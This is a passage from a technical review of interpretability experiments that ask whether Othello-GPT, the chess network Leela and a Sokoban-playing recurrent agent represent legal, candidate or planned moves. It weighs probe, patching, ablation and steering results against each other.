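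The training games contained no illegal moves, so the network had no obvious reason to learn a feature for "the latest move was illegal". The probes may be picking up side effects. For example, every legal move flips at least one disc, so a probe could detect many illegal moves by the absence of newly flipped discs. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the information their probes extract.

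These probes therefore measure something different from the legal-move features found by He and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues. In the example from row D, a legal-move feature for D2 should be active before Black moves, when D2 is one of the possible next moves. Cao and colleagues' probes apply after Black has played D2 or the researchers have substituted D6. At that point, the network is predicting White's reply, and its legal-move features refer to White's options.

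## Whether Othello-GPT's legal-move features are candidate moves

Othello-GPT was trained on games in which every legal move was equally likely, so comparing the legal moves would not have improved its predictions. Its legal-move features still resemble a list of options, because several are active in most positions, each refers to a particular move, and at most one of those moves comes next.

### What the training rewards

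The training loss for each prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the move that actually came next. If a position has $K$ legal moves and the training games choose among them at random, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a=1}^{K} \ln p(a) \geq \ln K,$$

and it reaches this minimum only when every legal move has probability $1/K$. With ten legal moves, the best output gives each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Suppose a network instead gave one move a probability of 0.5 and divided the rest equally among the other nine. Its average loss would be 2.67, however good its favourite was.

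Othello-GPT's training penalises any preference among legal moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that games like those used in training capture valid sequences of moves but not strategic depth. The network outputs nearly equal probabilities for the legal moves, and a program outside the network picks one by sampling.

The original paper's description of its training data could undermine this argument. Li and colleagues write that they sampled games uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, that is, from all possible complete games. Taken literally, this would make a move more common if more games could follow it, which would give the network a reason to estimate where each move leads. But Nanda and colleagues describe the training moves as uniform choices among the legal ones, and Singh and colleagues report that the network learns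 to predict a uniform distribution.

The argument concerns only what training rewards, and a network can contain computations that its training didn't require. So the argument suggests that Othello-GPT probably doesn't evaluate moves, but it can't rule this out.

### Applying the five tests

The legal-move features automatically pass the test of activity without choice, as would a program that only listed the legal moves. The test also rules out little here, because a network can't contain a feature for the move already chosen when its moves are sampled outside it.

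No published experiments seem to directly test these features for competition, sensitivity to consequences or early influence. Training gives little reason to expect competition. When an eleventh move becomes legal, the probability of each of the other ten should fall from 1/10 to 1/11, and the softmax does this without any change in their logits.

Nanda observed that the last MLP seemed to lower a particular logit, but lowered it less after a patch elsewhere in the network. Nanda interprets this as redundancy, probably a result of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The effect helps keep one logit stable, but it isn't evidence of competition, in which support for one move suppresses another.

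Testing sensitivity to consequences takes care in Othello, because a move's legality already depends on one consequence, whether it flips at least one disc. In the earlier example from row D, Black can play D2 because this traps the white discs on D3 and D4 against a black disc on D5. If D4 were black, D2 would still be legal but would trap only D3. Neurons that detect the longer pattern would switch off, and neurons that detect the shorter one would switch on. Both sets would appear to respond to the move's outcome, although they only match patterns on the board.

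A better pair of positions would share the pattern but differ in what White can do next, such as whether White can take a corner. Corners are valuable because no one can trap a disc there. A network that only computes which moves are legal should give Black's move the same logit in both positions.

The closest existing evidence comes from the latent saliency maps of Li and colleagues, who changed the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In their examples, the squares that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If the network also assessed where the move would lead, other squares should often have mattered too. This is useful evidence against such an assessment, but it comes from a few example boards and covers only the top move in each.

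Researchers have partly tested whether these features have selective effects. When Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, the move's logit fell much more in positions where that pattern made it legal than in positions where a different pattern did. The ablation largely preserved the other predictions. For the 48 squares outside the centre, in positions with $K$ legal moves, the network's $K$ most probable moves were still all legal 99.8% of the time. In one example, the probability of the affected move ended up between those of the legal and illegal moves.

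The published results don't include the odds between the other legal moves or a check of the board representation after the ablation. Even if the ablation affected only one move, the feature might merely add to that move's logit. The feature for "b-3 is legal" in He and colleagues' smaller network can do little else, because it is in the last layer.

Features for later moves are also unlikely to affect the current prediction, because in random games this would push the probabilities away from $1/K$ and increase the loss. The network could still compute information for later use, such as which discs each legal move would flip. This would reduce the computation needed after the next move, but it wouldn't require the network to favor one move over another.

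### Editing the board inside the network

Researchers have intervened on the board representation much more often than on the legal-move features that depend on it. Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and chose one disc to change the colour of. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until their probe decoded the changed board. They then compared the new board's $N$ legal moves with the network's $N$ most probable moves, and counted both the legal moves left out and the illegal moves included.

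Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method. They added the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square to the activations at each layer. In the table, the figures for the unedited network compare its original predictions with the legal moves on the changed board:

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
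| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, giving a board that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove the signal that the latest move flipped a disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Each legal move missing from the network's list leaves room for one illegal move, so an average of 2.7 errors means the unedited network listed about 1.35 illegal moves. After most of the edits, it listed almost none. The boards that legal play can't reach are especially informative, because the network can't have memorised their legal moves.

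In the row D example, suppose an edit turns the black disc on D5 white. No black disc now closes the line, so D2 should disappear from the predictions. The edit might also make other moves legal or illegal, because one disc can belong to several lines. The network's predictions therefore depend on its representation of the board, as they should if the legal-move features describe the position.

However, these experiments can't rule out that legal-move features are candidate moves, because a network that evaluated its options would also drop D2 once D2 became illegal. Settling the question requires changing the legal-move features themselves, or changing where a move leads while keeping it legal.

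### Limits of the board edits

The edits are also less precise than one might expect from the low error rates. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers one after another. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only once they had edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or may partly undo the edit. Nanda had earlier made edits at a single layer, but called them the weakest part of the work because they needed tuning, were imperfect and covered only individual cases.

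Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and found that single-layer edits could work almost perfectly but sometimes also changed how the network represented other squares. In one position, changing A1 from white to black shouldn't have affected the legal moves, but the edit also changed the represented colour of B2, and the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, either because the network stores the two squares together or because the probe had learned that their colours are correlated.

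Baldwin also replaced the network's representation of the entire board by working backwards from the probe to calculate a full set of activations for a board from a different game, then overwriting the network's activations with them. Across about 28,000 replacements, the predictions fitted the new board best when Baldwin made the change at layer 4 or 5. When the change was made at earlier layers, the network mostly rebuilt the original board from the list of moves, while at later layers the new activations lacked information that the network had already computed for finding legal moves.

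The replacement gives stronger evidence than a single-disc edit does that the legal-move features derive from the board. It may destroy everything the board probe doesn't capture, including any separate list of options, yet the later layers still largely separate legal from illegal moves. The separation is imperfect, partly because attention still brings in information from the real game.

Editing a board representation that probes can read doesn't always change a network's predictions as expected. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network whose top moves were legal about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from its activations, but edits to the board there didn't have the expected effect. In a four-layer network, the edits worked about as well as in the original eight-layer Othello-GPT.

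In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what Othello networks learn about the board. They assigned random labels of 0 or 1 to boards, trained the networks briefly on 100 examples, and checked how the networks labelled other boards, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale from 0 (no separation between different boards) to 1 (perfect separation), their transformer scored 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves. The four other types of network they tested showed the same pattern.

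So the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal. This fits their training, in which two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct output, even if one is winning and the other is lost. The result is only indirect evidence about evaluation, because boards with the same legal moves are probably similar in other ways too, and the test used only the first ten moves of the game.

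### Legal moves as the first half of a search

The best argument for treating legal-move features as candidates is that a search needs a set of moves to evaluate. A chess program typically generates the legal moves and then evaluates them. Othello-GPT may have learned to generate moves but not to evaluate them. In a network trained to win, the same features might feed an evaluation.

This is true of the other network, whose later layers would evaluate the moves, but it doesn't make Othello-GPT's features candidates. Another network could also use the board features to evaluate moves, and that wouldn't make "D5 is mine" a candidate move. Othello-GPT also has few layers left in which to evaluate moves, since its legal-move neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6 and its last layer is layer 7.

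An experiment by Baldwin shows that a network can give some legal moves higher probabilities than others without evaluating them. Baldwin generated 5 million games in which the players used a fixed ranking of all the squares, starting from one corner of the board. They played the highest-ranked legal move 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. With ten legal moves, the highest-ranked move should therefore have a probability of 0.82 and the others 0.02 each.

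A network can't produce these probabilities by adding a fixed amount to the logit of each legal move. Suppose A ranks above B and B above C. If A is legal, B and C should be equally likely. If A is illegal and B is the highest-ranked legal move, B should be 41 times as likely as C in a position with ten legal moves. Fixed additions would keep the odds of B against C the same in both cases. To match the training games, the network has to make B's support depend on whether A is legal, which is a form of competition. But the ranking never depends on where a move leads, so there is nothing to evaluate, and the network's features wouldn't be candidate-action features even if they passed a test of competition.

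Baldwin didn't test for competition but tried to change the favoured corner. A probe could identify this corner with up to 99% accuracy, although a similar probe reached 93% on the network trained without any bias, because the discs on the board give a strong clue. Adding the direction for a different corner didn't change the preference selectively. It sometimes changed the most probable move, but the old favourite remained more likely than the other legal moves, and a stronger edit made all moves, including illegal ones, about equally likely. The edit also disturbed the board representation, which later layers restored.

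### Networks trained on expert games

Expert games are a better place to look for evaluation, because experts prefer some moves to others and often look ahead to choose them. Li and colleagues trained a second network, the championship network, on about 80% of a collection of 140,000 games, most of them apparently from serious competition. Its loss is lower when it gives more probability to the moves that experts play. But this rewards imitation rather than winning, and the network might imitate experts fairly well by learning rules such as "take a corner when you can".

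Unlike the saliency maps for the network trained on random games, the maps for this network show that many squares matter besides those that make a move legal. Li and colleagues conclude that the network learned to make strategically good moves. The maps fit a network that evaluates moves, but they also fit one that uses a collection of rules linking features of the board to expert moves. The rule about corners would make the corner square important without any comparison between moves. Li and colleagues measured how often the top move was illegal (5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the random-game network), but not how good the legal moves were.

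Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared the same two networks. One of their tests, called compression, uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both, where accepting a move means giving it a probability above 1%. Another test, distinction, uses two different boards. Its recall score is the share of continuations legal on only one of the boards that the network also accepts on only that board. In a third test, the researchers let each network play its most probable moves but replaced some of them with random legal moves, and counted the games that stayed legal:

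| Test | Random-game network | Championship network |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The first two rows may make the championship network look worse than it is. Experts almost never play some legal moves, so a network that imitates them should give those moves less than 1% probability even if it represents them as legal. This lowers its recall. A single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations fails the compression test, so small differences near the threshold could also make the network fail. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) presents its own method as an improvement partly because the method doesn't rely on such sensitive thresholds.

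The result with replaced moves is harder to dismiss, because the test only checked whether the network's top move was legal. After a few moves that experts would avoid, the championship network's top move was often illegal. To reject a bad move by looking ahead, a network has to represent, at least roughly, the position that would follow it. This network seems to handle such positions poorly even when they occur in the game. It might still look ahead along lines that experts would play, but the result makes it less likely that the network has a general ability to evaluate moves.

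Some of this weakness probably comes from having far fewer training games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven types of language model on the same two collections. With 20,000 games each, the models' top moves were illegal 4.8–19.7% of the time on championship games and 23.7–41.5% on random ones. The error rate fell below 0.1% only with the full set of random games. Championship games therefore aren't harder to learn from than random ones, at least when the test games are also championship games.

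Yuan and Søgaard also asked their models for two moves at once, which they regard as a test of longer-term planning. After training on all the championship games, the models made errors 21.9–37.2% of the time, compared with 3.3–13.7% for one move. But Yuan and Søgaard scored only whether the moves were legal, so a model could do well by tracking the board accurately, without representing which moves were good.

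No published study seems to have checked whether the activations of a network trained on championship games track the quality of individual moves. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues comes closest to measuring who is ahead. After further training on the task, a transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that pretraining. But the further training taught it to output this comparison, and disc count describes the current board. It doesn't measure what a move would achieve or reliably predict who will win.

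### The verdict, and an experiment that could overturn it

Othello-GPT's legal-move features are best understood as predictive state features that describe what the rules allow. They refer to particular moves, are active for moves that nobody plays, and affect the logits, but the network does not seem to evaluate those moves. No experiment has found a later component that evaluates them, the saliency maps suggest that little besides legality matters, and training penalises any preference that evaluation might produce. The direct tests are incomplete, but it would be surprising if they showed that this network compares its options. The question is still open for the championship network.

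To overturn the verdict, researchers could collect pairs of positions with the same number of legal moves. In both positions, the same pattern would make a particular move legal, but the move would let the opponent take a corner in only one. They would double the strength of the legal-move feature and measure how much the move's logit rose. If the logit consistently rose less when the move gave away a corner, later layers would probably be combining the feature with information about the outcome. The difference would have to persist when different discs exposed the corner, and disappear in control pairs where the same number of discs changed but the corner stayed safe.

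The same experiment would be more likely to succeed on the championship network, or on one trained to win. Researchers could score every legal move with a strong Othello program and choose pairs whose outcomes differed for many reasons besides corners. If the legal-move feature's effect followed those scores even for moves the network rejected, the feature would stand for a candidate move in that network.

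## Future and rejected moves in the chess network Leela

Leela is a better place than Othello-GPT to look for candidate moves, because its training rewards good moves and not just legal ones. The policy head learns to match the results of a search, so a network that worked out where each move leads would have a lower training loss. The policy head also plays well without the outer search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a bot using only a policy network, slightly smaller than the one they studied, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. But strong play alone isn't evidence of search, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out.

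Leela's policy head computes a move's logit from the activations of only two squares, the one where the piece starts and the *target square* where it lands. If the network represents a move it might play later, the activations of that move's two squares are therefore a natural place to look.

### The square where a later move would land

Jenner and colleagues tested this idea on chess puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved, that a much smaller network could not solve, and in which the opponent had only one plausible reply. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. They count each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third.

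For each puzzle, they created a corrupted version by changing one detail, such as adding a pawn. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then patched activations from the corrupted position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured each patch's effect by the fall in the winning move's *log odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

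Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55. The corrupted square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's target in the middle layers and the first move's target in the late ones.

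Leela evidently plays the knight move partly because of something it represents at h4. That could be the rook move, but h4 is also tactically important in the current position, because a rook there would attack along the file once the black pawn left it. The corrupted square in this example was h6, where a piece would block that attack. Patching h4 may therefore have signalled to later layers that a rook there would be blocked, much as the edits to the maze-solving network gave a false location for the cheese. Comparing Leela with the small network helps to exclude simple facts of this kind, but only those that a network with 390,000 parameters can use, and Leela has about 280 times as many parameters.

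In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so the results mainly describe sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

They found no similar effect for the square of the opponent's reply. This is surprising if the network follows the line move by move, since the rook move works only after the pawn has captured the knight. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Later probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, so the network does represent them, though patching doesn't show how it uses them.

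### How information reaches the first move

If a later move influences the first one, attention has to carry information between their squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one for information passing from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

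Setting this one weight to zero reduced the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The head therefore carries important information from h4 to g6. That information could be that the rook will go to h4 and give checkmate, or that a rook on h4 would attack the king, which is true of the position whatever White plans to do.

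Jenner and colleagues also identified *piece-movement heads*, whose attention follows how a particular piece moves. They counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. They thought Leela might use these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move. To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the link back to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its effects.

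In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence in the study that Leela uses the consequences of a later move, because the blocked information is about a piece on a square it has not yet reached.

Even so, the network might compute that information as part of describing the board. Chess players learn to notice squares from which a piece could give check, whether or not they intend to use them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues found a feature in a newer version of Leela that is active on squares where the player's queen or rook could give check. A network would need something like a rook head to compute such a feature, and blocking that head would weaken any move that depends on it.

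The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move's target square from the activations and the first move's target. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the probe uses information about the position or about a candidate move. The puzzles have only one good continuation and Leela solves all of them, so the position almost completely determines the third move. A probe that found the square from which a piece could give checkmate would often be right.

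Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle. They say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines, a process they suggest one might call search.

### Positions with two good lines

Cruz, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that Leela compares alternative moves. Cruz selected 609 puzzles from more than 4 million. In each, Leela gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% each, and assigned high probability to one continuation of each line. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. The corrupted version of each position made both first moves worse.

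Patching the target square of line B's third move often raised the log odds of A, and patching A's third move often raised the log odds of B. This could mean that Leela compares the lines and favors one when the other is rated worse, but the softmax would have the same effect even if the lines didn't compete inside the network. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and the remaining moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's logit by 1 and changes nothing else, A's probability rises to 63% and its log odds rise by 0.73. To check for an effect beyond the softmax, researchers could measure the odds of A against an unrelated move C. If disrupting B's third move raised these odds, something inside the network must be strengthening A or weakening C.

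The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that the later squares of both lines seem to affect Leela's choice, with each line's later squares supporting that line's first move, even though Leela's top move in each position belongs to at most one of the two lines. However, the published figures are averages over groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, so they could combine some puzzles in which Leela represents only line A with others in which it represents only line B. Cruz also notes that Leela's preference between the two first moves was still noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

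Head L12H12 seemed to carry information from A's third move to A's first and from B's third to B's first, but little between the two lines. This suggests that any comparison of the lines happens elsewhere, perhaps only at the output. In a few positions Cruz constructed by hand, where both first moves led to checkmate, the head did carry information between the lines. Leela's training probably included very few such positions, since Cruz found none in the entire puzzle collection.

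Cruz acknowledges being unable to tell whether the results reflect true planning or "sophisticated pattern matching". Several findings make pattern matching plausible. The head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square just moved to and the next move goes to a different square, especially if the line ends in checkmate. L12H17 matters more when the line does not end in checkmate. In puzzles where the first three moves go to three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. A network that had learned many tactical patterns might have heads specialised in this way.

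The same patterns matter at different depths. The attention head L12H12 responds to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether these are moves two and three or moves four and five, and it can carry information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. Patching the seventh move's square still has a small effect. A collection of patterns could also produce these results, but the patterns would have to apply to positions that are not yet on the board, which is a limited form of look-ahead.

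Lin and colleagues provide further evidence that Leela handles different moves separately. They approximated each attention and MLP step in the newer network with sparse features, then listed the 100 features that most affected the probability of each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% for random lists. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% for the other move.

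So the features for the network's top two moves probably don't suppress each other on a large scale, although an average over all pairs of features could hide a few strong connections. Lin and colleagues interpret the separation as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The same separation would also appear in a network that used a separate set of rules to score each move and never evaluated the positions those moves led to.

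### Making a move appear to fail

One of Lin and colleagues' case studies comes closer to testing evaluation. In the position they examined, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. The network assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture, on d7.

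Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity to h7, making the pawn there appear defended, the probability of the queen capturing that pawn fell to 9.3%. A later feature, which marks squares where the queen or rook could give check, also became 31.5% weaker at h7. This later feature was active even though the network preferred a different move, and it responded to a change in whether the queen's capture would succeed.

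This fall could occur because the option's outcome has become worse, or because the network follows a simple rule against capturing defended pawns with the queen, since the edited feature describes the board. The case study can't rule out such a rule because it covers only one position and one way for the move to fail.

Another edit to the same position shows how a feature that describes the situation behaves when researchers measure its effect on several moves. Lin and colleagues removed a feature that detects White's own pawns, but only at g2, where White has a pawn with no role in the checkmate. They published the logits:

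| | Queen takes h7 | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 | Odds of the pawn capture against queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.04 | 2.26 | 1.95 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Pawn feature removed at g2 | 3.53 | −0.79 | −2.24 | 4.3 to 1 |

The probability of checkmate rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. The other two logits changed even more, and so did the odds between them, because a missing pawn matters for many moves. Anyone who looked only at the checkmating move might have concluded that the feature suppresses the queen capture. The maze-solving experiments had the same problem, and so do Jenner and colleagues' patches, which replace everything the network represents at a square. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports the odds between unaffected moves.

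### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Positions where Leela finds a good move and then plays something else should be especially useful for studying rejected options. Using the logit lens, Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles where the solution was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*, using criteria similar to Jenner and colleagues'. They also required that Leela find the rest of the line when given the correct first move.

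In one case, the solution is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability reaches 88% at layer 10 and is still 61% at layer 13, but falls to 12% in the output. Two quieter rook moves end up with higher probabilities, 40% and 23%. Similarly, across the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice and 76.9% of the correct first moves give check, but 68.3% of the moves Leela plays instead are quiet.

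The training objective did not favor these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy head would therefore have learned to prefer the solution.

The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments to see whether Leela still looks ahead in these positions. The results were similar, though the causal effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 lowered the solution's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

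The original experiments by Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, so the information at the third move's square could have been part of a plan the network had already chosen. In the forgotten puzzles, the same kind of information is present and affects the solution's probability even though Leela plays a different move, so it can't be only a chosen-action feature. It could still be a predictive state feature, since whether a rook could give checkmate from a square doesn't depend on the player noticing it.

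Sandmann and colleagues attribute the reversals to a preference for safe play. They scored moves with hand-written measures from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, and found that later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They then used positions from ordinary games to calculate a direction in the activations that increases the emphasis on reducing threats. Pushing the activations the opposite way at layer 13 made Leela choose the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

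### Rejected options or earlier drafts

A forgotten solution might be an option that later layers evaluate and reject, or it might be an earlier draft of the output, which changes as each layer adds to it. The logit lens can't distinguish these because it always ranks all the legal moves, so some move ranks first at every layer.

Leela's top move often changes several times before the output. In one puzzle Leela solves, the winning knight move leads at layer 6 with 27%. A losing queen check overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, the knight move leads again at layer 11, and a rook move leads at layer 12 with 52%. In the output, the knight move is back on top with 88%. Leela may be considering three options in turn, or the changes may come from a running total to which different rules contribute at different layers.

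The middle layers also play weakly. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version that stopped at layer 11 had a rating of 1117, while the full network had 2268. Weak players often favor checks and captures, and most solutions to the forgotten puzzles are checks, captures, or both. The middle layers could therefore rank some of these solutions first through a rule of thumb that happens to be right.

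Chance can't explain all of them, however. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the solution was still the top move just before the last layer. Removing the one weight in L12H12 displaced the solution in 29.9% of them, so in those cases its lead depended on information from the square of a later move.

The 71.7% steering result is hard to interpret because the edit makes Leela more aggressive in general, and the right move in a puzzle is often aggressive. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those where the correct move had never ranked first at any layer. The higher success rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that earlier support for the solution made it easier to recover. This would be true whether the network had narrowly rejected the move as an option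 or later contributions had narrowly outweighed it as a draft.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top move after the final attention step, so the last MLP must displace it. This MLP can't collect new information from other squares, but it could still reject a move because of consequences that earlier layers had worked out and stored at the move's squares. However, the general shift toward safety fits a simpler mechanism, in which the MLP lowers the scores of risky-looking moves whether or not the risk is justified.

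Sandmann and colleagues compared the correct move with Leela's choice in the forgotten puzzles by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. Leela's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move in 97.0% of the puzzles. This shows that Leela can rate the better position higher once that position is its input, but not that it had already evaluated the position when choosing the move.

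The forgotten solutions are therefore better described as earlier choices that the network replaced than as moves it evaluated and rejected. Some of them depend on information about later moves, which remains in the network after it favors another move. But no experiment has found a component that takes the rejected move as input and evaluates its consequences. This description would be wrong if the last layer lowered the scores of failing sacrifices much more than those of similar sacrifices that succeed.

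### Leela's results on the five tests

Leela does better on the tests than Othello-GPT, mainly because later moves clearly affect its current choice:

| Test | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity without choice | The third move's square still matters in forgotten puzzles | Passes, as many state features would |
| Competition | Disrupting one line often raises the other line's log odds | Not shown, because the softmax could cause this |
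| Sensitivity to consequences | Making h7 appear defended weakens the queen capture, and blocking a piece's future effects weakens the first move | Passes in part |
| Selective effect | Patches replace everything at a square, and steering changes a general preference | Not shown |
| Early influence | Patching the third move's square and removing one weight in L12H12 both change the first move | Passes the basic version |

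Leela's success on the basic test of early influence shows that the network uses information about squares that matter only if play continues in a certain way. No published experiment on Leela seems to include the stricter version, which replaces the features for one later move with those for another. Researchers could run this test on pairs of puzzles with almost identical boards but different third moves.

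Even success on that version would not show whether Leela evaluates its options. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles could be used to test this, in an experiment like the one that could overturn the conclusion about Othello-GPT. Each puzzle has an original position and a corrupted version that differs in one detail, and the first move that wins in the original is poor in the corrupted version. If, with similar controls, doubling the strength of a feature for that move raised the move's logit less in the corrupted position than in the original, or lowered it, later layers would probably be evaluating the move.

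## Planned pushes and map features in a Sokoban network

In Leela, the activations at one square can mix a possible later move with facts about that square, and patching the square replaces both. A much smaller network that plays Sokoban mostly represents them in separate channels. Some channels mark where the targets and boxes are, others mark where the boxes will go, and a few mark the agent's next step. Researchers can therefore compare predictive state features, chosen-action features and features that may stand for candidate actions within one network.

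### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 playing area.

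The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels laid out like the board. For each step the player takes, the network runs through all three layers three times (each run is a *tick*) and keeps its memory for the next step. The filters connect each square only with its neighbours, so detailed information spreads about one square per layer, although a summary of the whole board also reaches every square. After the last tick, a small MLP turns the final layer's activations into scores for the possible steps.

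Training rewards the network for placing boxes and finishing levels, and penalises it slightly for every step. Unlike Leela, the network has no search program to imitate and no simulator of the game, but extra computation still improves its play. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it stand still for six steps at the start, the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. Without the forced wait, the network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box. When the researchers replaced such a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network usually then acted exactly as it would have after the circle, so the circles seem to serve mainly as extra computing time.

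### Reading future pushes from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent and asked whether it plans. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans had to influence what it did. An agent could meet all three requirements by forming one plan, finding a fault in it and repairing it, without holding several plans at once.

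To look for plans, they labelled every square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never". A second set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both depend on what the agent goes on to do. Linear probes then tried to predict the labels from the activations at the square, and other probes tried to do it from the raw board. The table gives the F1 scores for box pushes, averaged over the four directions and "never":

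| What the probe reads | Activations in layer 2 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|
| The square alone | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| The square and its eight neighbours | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The network's activations beat the raw board in the first row, but this is a weak test because one square of the board can't show where a box will go. The second row is more informative, because adding the neighbouring squares helps the raw-board probe a great deal but hardly helps the probe on the network's activations. The activations at one square therefore already contain information about the rest of the level. That information could still be a fact about the level, such as "the shortest route from a box to a target leads down from here".

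Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions ordered by time step. Probes that read an entire layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to organise its plan by location instead, representing what will happen at each square.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

If the decoded arrows represent a plan the agent is still forming, they should become more accurate while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They compared the arrows at each tick with what the agent later did, and the match improved over those ticks.

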